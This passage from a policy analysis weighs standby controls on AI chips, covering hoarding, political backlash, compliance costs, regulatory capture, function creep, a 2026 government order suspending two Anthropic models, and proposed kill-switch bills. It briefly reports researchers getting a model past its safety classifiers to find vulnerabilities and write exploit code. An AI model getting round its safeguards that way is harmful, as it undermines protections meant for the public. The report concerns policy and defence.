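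Hoarded chips would also become more useful over time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a task threefold each year, then after about two years a hidden stock of 1,000 chips could do work that takes 10,000 chips now. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, sixtyfold a year, this would take about seven months.

In the worked example, hoarding alone would make the controls worse than having none only if it cut a halt's chance of success from 0.8 to about 0.31. But smaller effects could combine to leave the controls barely better than none. If hoarding lowered the chance of success to 0.6 and risk compensation raised the probability of danger to 0.15, the expected loss would be 7.9, compared with 8.2 without controls.

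A registry based on chipmakers' past sales would at least show who first bought the chips, while one based on holders' declarations would miss any chips they chose not to declare. Location checks that apply only to the next generation of chips would make older chips more attractive to anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring.

### Backlash

Pause campaigns could also damage the political support that standby controls depend on. The policy writer Anton Leicht made this case in *Press Play To Continue*, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centers. He argues that ideas backed by the left and right fringes of American politics rarely become law. Moderates who want to look balanced can easily do so by condemning the moratorium, and its association with AI safety may make them warier of AI safety in general.

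Activists often reply that a radical demand makes a moderate version look reasonable. Leicht thinks this works only when moderates share the radicals' goals. He writes that Democratic moderates such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill's whole premise within hours of its introduction, with "idiocy" among the words used. He also expects that any pause Congress passed would be domestic, without a treaty, because legislators would want a quick win before the primaries. Chips, money and researchers would then move to other countries, where safety advocates would have less influence.

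The hostile reaction to the bill is evidence about AI politics, but from only one bill. It does not show that either senator became less willing to support milder measures. PauseAI makes the contrary prediction that a public movement could make governance efforts significantly more likely to succeed, which is also untested.

Leicht's argument applies only weakly to controls that stop short of a pause. Chip tracking has mainstream sponsors in both parties, which he says a pause lacks, and they support it for reasons to do with China. His plan starts with transparency, safety reporting and more government capacity to use the information, followed by independent audits. He considers it fortunate that frontier AI depends on large, trackable organisations. A duty to report chip stocks would fit that plan reasonably well, but compulsory consolidation would be harder to present as a modest step.

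A chip registry could lose support because pause advocates also want it. Opponents could quote PauseAI's plan to politicians who support chip tracking because of smuggling, and the registry could not pass the four-bloc legislature without those politicians. Pause advocates therefore have a tactical reason to say little about chip tracking. But if they kept quiet and their motives came out later, people who suspect that the controls are a step toward a halt would have better grounds for that suspicion.

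## Who gains when AI chips are consolidated

Standby controls could favor large chip holders even if no government ever orders a halt. Registering chips, filing reports and receiving inspectors all carry some fixed costs, so small holders pay more per chip. And if governments steer small buyers toward renting, as Barnett recommends, the largest cloud companies gain customers who would otherwise have bought their own hardware. Both effects could make it harder for rivals to challenge the leading firms.

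### What compliance costs per chip

Suppose a firm with n chips pays a fixed amount F each year for staff, lawyers and site visits, plus a small amount c for each chip. Then

compliance cost per chip = F/n + c

In this invented example, F is $250,000, c is $5, and each chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, or $6,000 a year.

| Chips held | Compliance cost per chip per year | As a share of the chip's yearly cost |
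|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,505 | 42% |
| 1,000 | $255 | 4% |
| 10,000 | $30 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | $7.50 | 0.1% |

A firm with 100 chips would probably give up owning them. A firm with 1,000 could keep its chips, but it would pay 34 times as much per chip as the largest holder.

The size of F depends on how officials check the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats on-site inspection as expensive and timing a chip's response to a query as relatively cheap, though timing shows little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that setting up a software version of the timing method and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million across all holders. Spread over 100,000 chips, roughly the number that Nvidia's tracking tool covers,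 that is less than $10 a chip, whoever owns them.

If the chipmaker runs the checks, small holders are at little disadvantage. Inspections and company attestations put the work on each holder instead, and some large holders have already done part of it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google was already tracking the location of AI chips in its data centers for security, according to two people who knew its operations. For a legislator who wants to stop smuggling but fears a halt, attestations give the government less of what it would need to impose one than location signals do, but they probably favour large firms more.

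### What renting would cost a small buyer

The rule on small buyers could matter much more. If a startup ran 500 chips all year, and renting them cost 50 cents an hour more per chip than owning them, it would pay about $2.2 million extra, almost nine times its compliance bill in the previous example. That money would go to cloud companies, some of which build competing models. The cloud companies could also raise their prices later or decline to serve the startup.

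The price gap is also invented, and many firms, such as those that need chips for only a few weeks, save money by renting. The rule would mostly hurt firms that keep their chips in steady use, such as smaller AI developers. It could also stop new cloud companies from forming, since they have to buy chips before they can rent them out.

Officials could track chips without requiring small firms to rent compute from their competitors. A small buyer could own chips in a monitored colocation site, though officials would have to watch for removals because the owner could still take the chips away.

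November's rule already favours firms by nationality, because it spares American-owned recipients the license if they report monthly.

### Stigler and the control of entry

Critics of AI regulation usually draw, directly or not, on the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that an industry seldom wants cash from the state, because new firms would enter to share it, and predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry instead. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Trucking firms also needed federal licenses, and the number operating fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, even though trucks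 carried far more freight.

Industries also use the details of rules against rivals. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, weight limits tended to be higher where railways made longer hauls and trucks threatened them less. A compute threshold could be used the same way, because a small change in the number could decide whether it covers a particular competitor.

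But some of Stigler's own evidence points the other way. When the government gave refineries quotas for cheap imported oil, the smallest got the equivalent of 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8%, because many small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. His test on licensed occupations was weak, with more than half of the results statistically insignificant. ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in his article. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", which people now associate with him.

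Sam Peltzman holds a milder view that fits chips better. As the blog Conversable Economist (2022) describes it, a rule can improve health or safety overall and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine works much more easily than small ones can, and the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis led many smaller banks to close or sell. On this view, a registry could favour large firms even if nobody designed it to.

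Some proposals would come closer to Stigler's airline licenses than the Chip Security Act, which would only show where chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster plans a bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the license before connecting. Whoever issued the licenses would decide who could compete.

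### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best measured case is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue. Regulators began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studies its effect on the technology vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor counts and similar services. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

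A week after enforcement began, the average site had dropped about two of its 14.5 vendors. The economists measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. This index rose 17% overall, from 146 to 171, and 25% in advertising. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell 6%.

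Websites chose which vendors to drop, so the vendors' own compliance costs are not the obvious explanation. Johnson and his coauthors suggest that websites may prefer large vendors because their products are better or carry less legal risk. A business choosing where to rent chips under a new tracking law might likewise pick Microsoft over a provider it had never heard of. An exemption for small providers would not stop customers from avoiding them, and might even make those providers look riskier.

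By the end of 2018 the index was back to 146, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated than before. Markets may recover from such a shock, or websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues warn against reading too much into the later figures, because they had no clean comparison group and the use of vendors had been growing anyway.

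The chip market might recover more slowly, because a website can restore a vendor with a small code change, while a firm that has cancelled a data center may need years to start again. The 17% figure does not apply to chips either. The vendor market as a whole started at 146 on the concentration index, partly because each site used so many vendors, and American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated only above 2,500. The study also has no data on prices, so it does not show that anyone paid more. It does show that a law can shift business to the largest firms within a week even if it never mentions size, and a limit on chip sales to small buyers would favor large firms by design.

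### What the large firms want

Chipmakers have mostly opposed controls on chips. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the text rules out requiring a kill switch. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a campaign by the company's general counsel to sell more chips to China. Nvidia softened its position only after its chief executive resigned over his links to a suspected spy. When it announced its tracking requirement on 30 November, it also signalled that it was open to supporting limits on exports to American adversaries, according to The Standard.

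The firms that most clearly gain from tracking are smaller ones that specialise in following sensitive shipments. Six of them wrote to Congress in support of the Chip Security Act, according to an NBC News report relayed in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*.

AI developers have gone further than the chipmakers, but on a different subject. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described a series of appeals on 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider mandatory audits, evaluators based inside AI companies and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government the power to block training. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Demis Hassabis of Google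 DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact, and Microsoft's AI chief said there was no way forward without regulation. None of these proposals includes a chip registry or limits on small buyers, so they are better evidence of how the firms would respond to a halt than of whether they want consolidation.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb the fixed costs and the makers of small custom models cannot. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) had made a related argument about Amodei's first essay, in September. It argued that an audit costs a startup about as much as it costs a large company, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does, and that Amodei had asked for audits without mentioning liability. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*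 objected that the evaluators he favours have personal and financial ties to Anthropic. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it.

Sacks has a good point about audits, but it applies less to chips. A business that adapts a small model on rented hardware has no chips to register. Legislators can also scale the duties to a company's size. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would base its audits on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

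The firms might also lose from the rules they are asking for. President Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He was dismissing their warnings, but he assumed that strict rules would ruin the firms, whereas Sacks expects the rules to protect them. The effect depends largely on which firms the rules cover. Townhall puts the best open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals could close half or more of that gap if Amodei's wait delayed only the leading firms, but the leaders would keep their lead if it delayed everyone.

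Exemptions for small clusters would remove most of the compliance burden, but they conflict with the purpose of the controls. Suppose the law exempts anyone with fewer than 1,000 chips. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model threefold each year, the exemption would have to fall to about 110 chips after two years to cover the same models. A firm with 110 chips would pay nearly $2,300 per chip in the example above. Legislators could leave the exemption at 1,000 chips and let the controls become less effective, or lower it and impose compliance costs on the firms it was meant to protect.

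### Whether large holders make a halt easier

Standby controls are easier to enforce when a few large holders have most of the chips, because officials have fewer sites to inspect and fewer executives to give orders to. But large holders also have more reason to resist the controls.

Stigler guessed that concentrated industries can spend more on political campaigns because their firms can't leave the work to hundreds of others. Suppose a halt would cost chip owners $100 billion in total. For a company that bears 30% of the loss, lobbying that makes a halt one percentage point less likely is worth $300 million. For a company that bears 0.1%, it is worth $1 million, and the company might sensibly let its larger rivals pay.

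Barnett lists the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the option. He expects the companies to lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own models to persuade the public, and cites a case where one company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. In his chart of how these pathways affect each other, company influence deepens society's dependence on AI and makes states less willing to accept inspections. The chart shows nothing that increases company influence, but his advice to steer small buyers to the cloud plausibly would increase it, since it sends money and customers to some of the companies whose lobbying he fears.

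He rates company influence as reversible, and Nvidia's reversal in November gives that rating some support, though it took a spy scandal to bring it about. The cloud companies may also resist a halt less than the developers would. Barnett's regime would let people keep using existing models, so companies that rent out chips would keep part of their income. They would lose that income if monitoring could not tell training from use and the chips had to be shut down. Reliable monitoring would therefore make a halt easier to accept as well as easier to verify.

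### How willing officials would have to be

The baseline sum assumed that the government always orders a warranted halt. Let v be the probability that it does so once it knows the danger is real. The controls raise a halt's chance of success by 0.6, but only if someone gives the order, so they are worth

0.1 × v × 0.6 × 90 − 1 = 5.4v − 1

Standby controls are worth 4.4 if officials always act and 1.7 if they act half the time. They are worth nothing if officials act less than about 19% of the time, because the government has then paid for equipment it is unlikely to use.

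This assumes officials are equally willing to order a halt with and without the controls. If consolidation strengthens opponents of a halt, the controls lower v. If officials would order a warranted halt half the time without the controls, the controls would do more harm than good only by lowering v below about 0.26.

That comparison overstates the case for consolidation, though, because a government could have a registry and leave small buyers alone. Suppose a registry alone raises the chance of a successful halt from 0.2 to 0.5 for a premium of 0.5, and adding consolidation raises it to 0.8 for a total premium of 1. With v at 0.5, the registry is worth 0.85 and the two together are worth 1.7. If consolidation lowered v to just below about 0.38, the registry alone would be better, although the two together would still be better than no controls.

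Nobody has measured how much consolidation would change officials' willingness to act. The effect may be small, because a few companies already hold most of the chips and would gain little power from small buyers' business. Small buyers' chips could still matter a great deal for enforcement, since even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for a dangerous training run. If so, consolidation is worth having even though it entrenches the largest companies. The case is weaker if small buyers include the next generation of cloud companies, which might have kept the largest ones in check.

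The evidence about v from 2026 is mixed. In June, officials moved quickly to order Anthropic, a large developer, to suspend two models. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement, even though several of the largest labs were asking for limits. Nvidia's case suggests how a large firm might bargain its way out of an order. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Marketplace he expected a deal in which Trump got Jensen Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips.

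## Using the controls for other purposes

Standby controls would benefit governments as well as large firms before anyone ordered a halt. A government that knows who holds AI chips, or can decide who may use them, could use that knowledge or power for purposes unrelated to dangerous AI. The controls would then not be neutral, even if they did not affect the chip market or the chance of a needless halt.

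### How records and powers change purpose

Scholars of technology law call this kind of repurposing function creep. Koops, in *The Concept of Function Creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". People start using a system for something different in kind, but the new use looks so much like an extension of the old one that nobody debates it. For Koops, the missing debate is what separates function creep from ordinary innovation. It would be function creep if a tax office got access to a chip registry through a quiet agreement between two agencies, but not if it asked Congress for access and won the vote.

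Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, thinks this account makes creep sound too much like an accident. His example is a system that controls workers' access to a company site, which the company can also use to track attendance or check for face masks. In his view, designers build such systems to be adaptable, so new uses are normal. A chip registry can do much less by itself than a face-recognition system, but as a list it is easier to copy and hand to another agency.

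Four conditions make repurposing more likely. The first is broad wording. For example, European data protection law restricts personal data to the purposes it was collected for, but Kornweitz points out that police and intelligence agencies can override this limit by appealing to national security. The second is secrecy, because people cannot contest a change they do not know about. The third is a single decision-maker, who can act without persuading anyone who might object. The fourth is that somebody already holds the data, which Kornweitz, citing the legal scholar Paul Bernal, treats as enough to create the risk.

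### The order against Anthropic's models

The clearest case in AI is from June 2026, when the American government used a power over exports to issue an order against two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, and both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) to block dangerous work on cybersecurity and other subjects. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

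Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, it needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

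The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. The company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. These are a company's tests of its own product, but outsiders could repeat them on the models that were still available.

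The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

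### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Under American export regulations, the Commerce Department can send one privately to a single company, telling it that it now needs a license for something the general rules let it export. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular Chinese buyers, and public restrictions often follow. A letter takes effect without a public consultation or a vote.

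The department does not need agreement inside the government either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review before the Anthropic letter and that the rules did not require one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to approve letters (S&P Global, 2026). The letter therefore met three of the conditions for repurposing: the department could read its power broadly, use it in secret and act alone.

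Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The worldwide restriction went far beyond that regulation, because it treated a Canadian engineer on a work visa in California the same as a military intelligence officer in Beijing.

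The larger legal problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to cloud software was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, then a bill, was meant to change that.

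Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the department's best reply would be that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because foreign laboratories can train their own models on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because skilled engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from deemed exports. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, a week before the department lifted it.

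Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that one-off actions like this can add up to a general rule before anyone decides to write one. November's rule on renting chips abroad, which also came before Congress acted, gives his argument some support, although the department at least published that rule.

### What the government explained, and whether it singled out Anthropic

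The government never published the finding behind the letter. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. Hoefer mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the department's evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from the center had tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

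Secrecy made it hard to judge a more serious suspicion. Just Security noted in June that some people were asking whether the government was targeting Anthropic again. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. The designation followed a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If many models could do what the Amazon report described, it is odd that only Anthropic received a letter.

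The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence against a grudge toward Anthropic. The government asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. CNA reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not "like the idea of the government picking the customers". Officials were evidently worried about powerful new models in general. But they threatened Anthropic with prosecution, whereas they only made a request to OpenAI. The order to Anthropic responded to a specific report about one product, and officials lifted it soon after Anthropic changed that product. The order can therefore be explained without a grudge, but outsiders cannot rule one out while the government's reasons remain private.

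### A quick order, quickly withdrawn

The June order supports the critics of standby controls in one respect. The Commerce Department used a power that it had mostly used to keep chips from Chinese buyers to stop, within hours, the sale of a commercial product to Americans as well as foreigners, before Congress or a court could object. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) adds that an executive order on AI signed ten days before the letter stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

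Supporters can answer that the order lasted only 18 days. Members of the House wrote to Lutnick within a week, and their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) called the order "a significant new application of export control authorities." Customers complained, and a group of cybersecurity experts urged the government to reverse its position. The government had good reason to compromise, since keeping Fable 5 off the market did little for security if other models could do the same things.

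But lifting the order did not put everything back as it was. When Anthropic announced that the order had been lifted, it also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, significant computing power for testing and research, and quick reports of serious attempts to get around its safeguards. Some of these commitments extended existing joint work. The government could also still threaten companies with such an order after withdrawing this one. When asked in July what would make the next company cooperate with an officially voluntary framework, Kessler replied that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal".

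The order was a weak model for a halt. It did not stop Anthropic from training new models, although it could have slowed research by cutting off foreign employees. Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous leading model. The order had no effect on Kimi K2.7 or on laboratories in other states. It also needed no registry, because the government only had to know where to send the letter. Anthropic had no way to tell foreign users from others, so an order aimed at foreigners reached everyone.

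If Anthropic had held reliable records of its users' nationality, the order would have caused less disruption to Americans and probably less protest. Such records would make each future order less harmful but also easier to issue, just as gun registers make confiscation easier. Companies now have a reason to collect this data. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and which of their tools call the restricted models.

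### Selling exceptions to the chip controls

The June order had a stated security purpose, but the history of AI chip licenses shows that a government can use the same export powers to raise money or win concessions in trade talks.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it $5.5 billion. In July the government reversed this decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a bargaining chip in talks with China, and Lutnick linked its return to a deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips in China. Nvidia told investors in its quarterly report that month that officials expected at least 15% but had published no regulation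 requiring it. The 2018 export-control act forbids the Commerce Department to charge a fee for considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. This followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to Lau and colleagues, and President Trump said the government would take 25% of the proceeds. The next month the White House put a 25% tariff on such chips when they entered the United States on their way from factories in Taiwan to China. Licensing records released by the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.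 Nvidia and AMD had delivered none of these chips by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China.

The administration argued that selling some chips would keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. This security argument might be right, but a payment of 15% or 25% does not make a chip safer in the hands of a Chinese buyer, so the payments served some other purpose.

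Trade talks have also weakened the controls. In November 2025, as part of a truce with China, the department suspended for a year a new rule that extended its export blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. By July 2026 it had added nobody to the blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited by S&P Global. It resumed adding companies that November, when it listed the data center company Megaspeed and six others.

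Using the controls for other purposes is a danger for people who want a halt as well as for those who fear one. If a president can trade export controls for magnets, he could also trade away a chip registry, or the inspections that make it useful, before anyone needed them.

### An emergency law used for tariffs

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can freeze assets, block transactions and "regulate" imports. The act grew out of a wartime law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. When Nixon announced the price freeze in August 1971, he also put a 10% surcharge on imports. Government lawyers later defended the surcharge under the 1917 law, which does not mention tariffs, and an appeals court accepted the argument. Congress passed the 1977 act partly to restrain presidents, but it kept the older law's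 wording about regulating imports.

For the next 47 years presidents used the act for sanctions but never for tariffs. In February 2025 President Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs and migration. In April he extended tariffs to most of the world, citing trade deficits. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $130 billion from them. The same day, Trump announced a new 10% tariff under a 1974 trade law that limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

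The courts did stop this repurposing, but it took a year, and the president had another law ready. Importers had to wait for a judgment, whereas Anthropic could end its case sooner by changing its product and offering to cooperate more with the government.

The words "regulate importation" looked safe for 47 years, until a president wanted tariffs badly enough to try using them as legal authority. A registry law that nobody had abused for a decade would also look safe, and most people would have stopped worrying about its wording.

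### Other uses for a chip registry

How a government could use a registry depends on what the registry records. IAPS sorts checks on exported chips by whether they verify where the chips are, who is using them or what the chips are doing. The most practical near-term methods would rely on exporters or accredited auditors working with the Commerce Department, so private firms would also hold some of the data.

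| What officials would know | Other uses it would make easier |
|---|---|
| Who holds chips, and how many | Trade leverage over countries that depend on American chips; favours to particular firms |
| Where the chips are | Industrial policy, such as steering electricity, permits or subsidies |
| Who rents them | Surveillance of users |
| What the chips are computing | Surveillance of research; pressure on a disfavoured firm |

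A registry of chip holders would show American negotiators which countries had the most to lose from a ban on further sales, and in which month a new data center most needed its next delivery. Negotiators can already learn much of this from export licenses and Nvidia's sales. The registry would add the most information where chips have changed hands or a country has bought them through intermediaries.

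Industrial policy is a milder case, and some of it would be useful. A government could use the list to plan power stations or lend idle chips to universities. But the list would also help an official prioritize one region's data centers over another's. In Koops's terms, the question is whether anyone debates the new use first.

Records of who rents chips are more sensitive. They would show which companies, universities and perhaps individuals were training models, how much they spent and when they expanded. An intelligence agency would want these records for foreigners, but it would have to look at everyone's to tell who was foreign. Anthropic faced the same problem under the June order, since it could not exclude foreign users without knowing who its American users were.

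Officials would need the least data to pressure a disfavoured firm, because they already know where the largest laboratories are. A registry would also let them apply pressure through surprise inspections, slow approvals or disputes over whether a declaration was complete. These would be harder to challenge than an open order because each would look like routine enforcement. The chip licenses that Representative Foster plans to propose would go much further, because whoever controlled them could disable a critic's hardware.

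A dedicated law might also reduce repurposing. Perez points out that neither the June order nor the defence that stopped OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face relied on a law designed for AI. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping AI systems. Officials who lack a suitable power may stretch another one, and the Anthropic letter looks like an example. But a registry alone would not help, because it gives nobody the power to stop anything. An official who wanted to block a model would still use the export rules, and would have better information when doing so.

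### What repurposing adds to the premium

In the baseline calculation, any expected harm from other uses, minus their benefits, adds to the premium. The controls were worth 4.4, so they are no longer worth having once this net harm exceeds 4.4.

That allowance of 4.4 is large compared with what happened in June. A whole halt counts as a loss of 10 on the same scale, while the June order removed two products for less than three weeks and close substitutes stayed on sale. It would take a great many such orders to add up to 4.4, but a lasting abuse could reach it, for example if officials used the registry to decide which firms could compete in AI. If such an abuse did as much harm as a halt, the controls would stop being worthwhile once its probability passed 44%.

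The allowance is smaller in the less favourable versions of the example:

| Assumption | Harm from other uses that would cancel the controls' value |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.4 |
| Officials order a warranted halt only half the time | 1.7 |
| Better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year | 1.4 |
| Both of these | 0.2 |

In the last row, there is almost no room for abuse because algorithmic progress reduces only the benefits of the controls. After about four and a half years at the threefold rate, the registry can no longer support a reliable halt, but a trade negotiator can still use it to find out who owns the chips. If officials kept the registry for the full ten years, the harm from other uses could not exceed 0.14 a year without making the whole scheme a net loss. If they closed it as soon as it could no longer support a reliable halt, the limit would be about 0.3 a year.

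This calculation should count only the harm that the registry adds. Without a registry, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models, sold exceptions to the chip controls and put nobody on its blacklist for months, and the president set his tariffs. These cases show that officials will stretch a power or sell exceptions to it, which is evidence of how often a registry's holders would be tempted, but not that the registry would make matters much worse. A confidential list of who holds large numbers of chips probably adds little to what the American government can already do to a firm it dislikes. Records of users and chips that officials can disable remotely would add more. Most of the allowance for misuse should therefore go to those stronger measures, and the case for them has to be correspondingly better.

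Suspicion of misuse can do damage even when no misuse occurs. Kornweitz describes how the UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric records of people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to intelligence agencies. Red Crescent workers in Syria, who helped collect such data, feared that the Syrian government would punish them as informants for the Americans. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. A foreign government that had watched Washington trade chip licenses for magnets might likewise refuse to declare its chips, however carefully American officials handled the registry. If such refusals cut a halt's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6, the controls would be worth 2.6 instead of 4.4, even if no one misused the records.

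## Safeguards meant to keep the controls on standby

Many of the harms described so far depend on how legislators write the law. They can define what justifies an order, limit how long it lasts, restrict who sees the records, and give judges or other officials a say. Most of these limits also make a warranted halt slower or less certain. The chip-tracking measures would not give anyone the power to stop AI work, but three other proposals in Congress would, and their drafts show how legislators are handling this tradeoff.

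### Three proposed powers to stop AI work

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

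| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials could stop | Use of a system already on offer to customers | Development, release or internal use of a model | Release of a model |
| What must be true first | A listed incident has already happened | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Officials judge the model unsafe |
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | Commerce Secretary, after consulting an under secretary | Not settled |
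| How long an order lasts | No limit | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Not published |
| Where a company can sue | Federal appeals court in Washington | Federal district court in Washington, usually only after a final order | Federal court |

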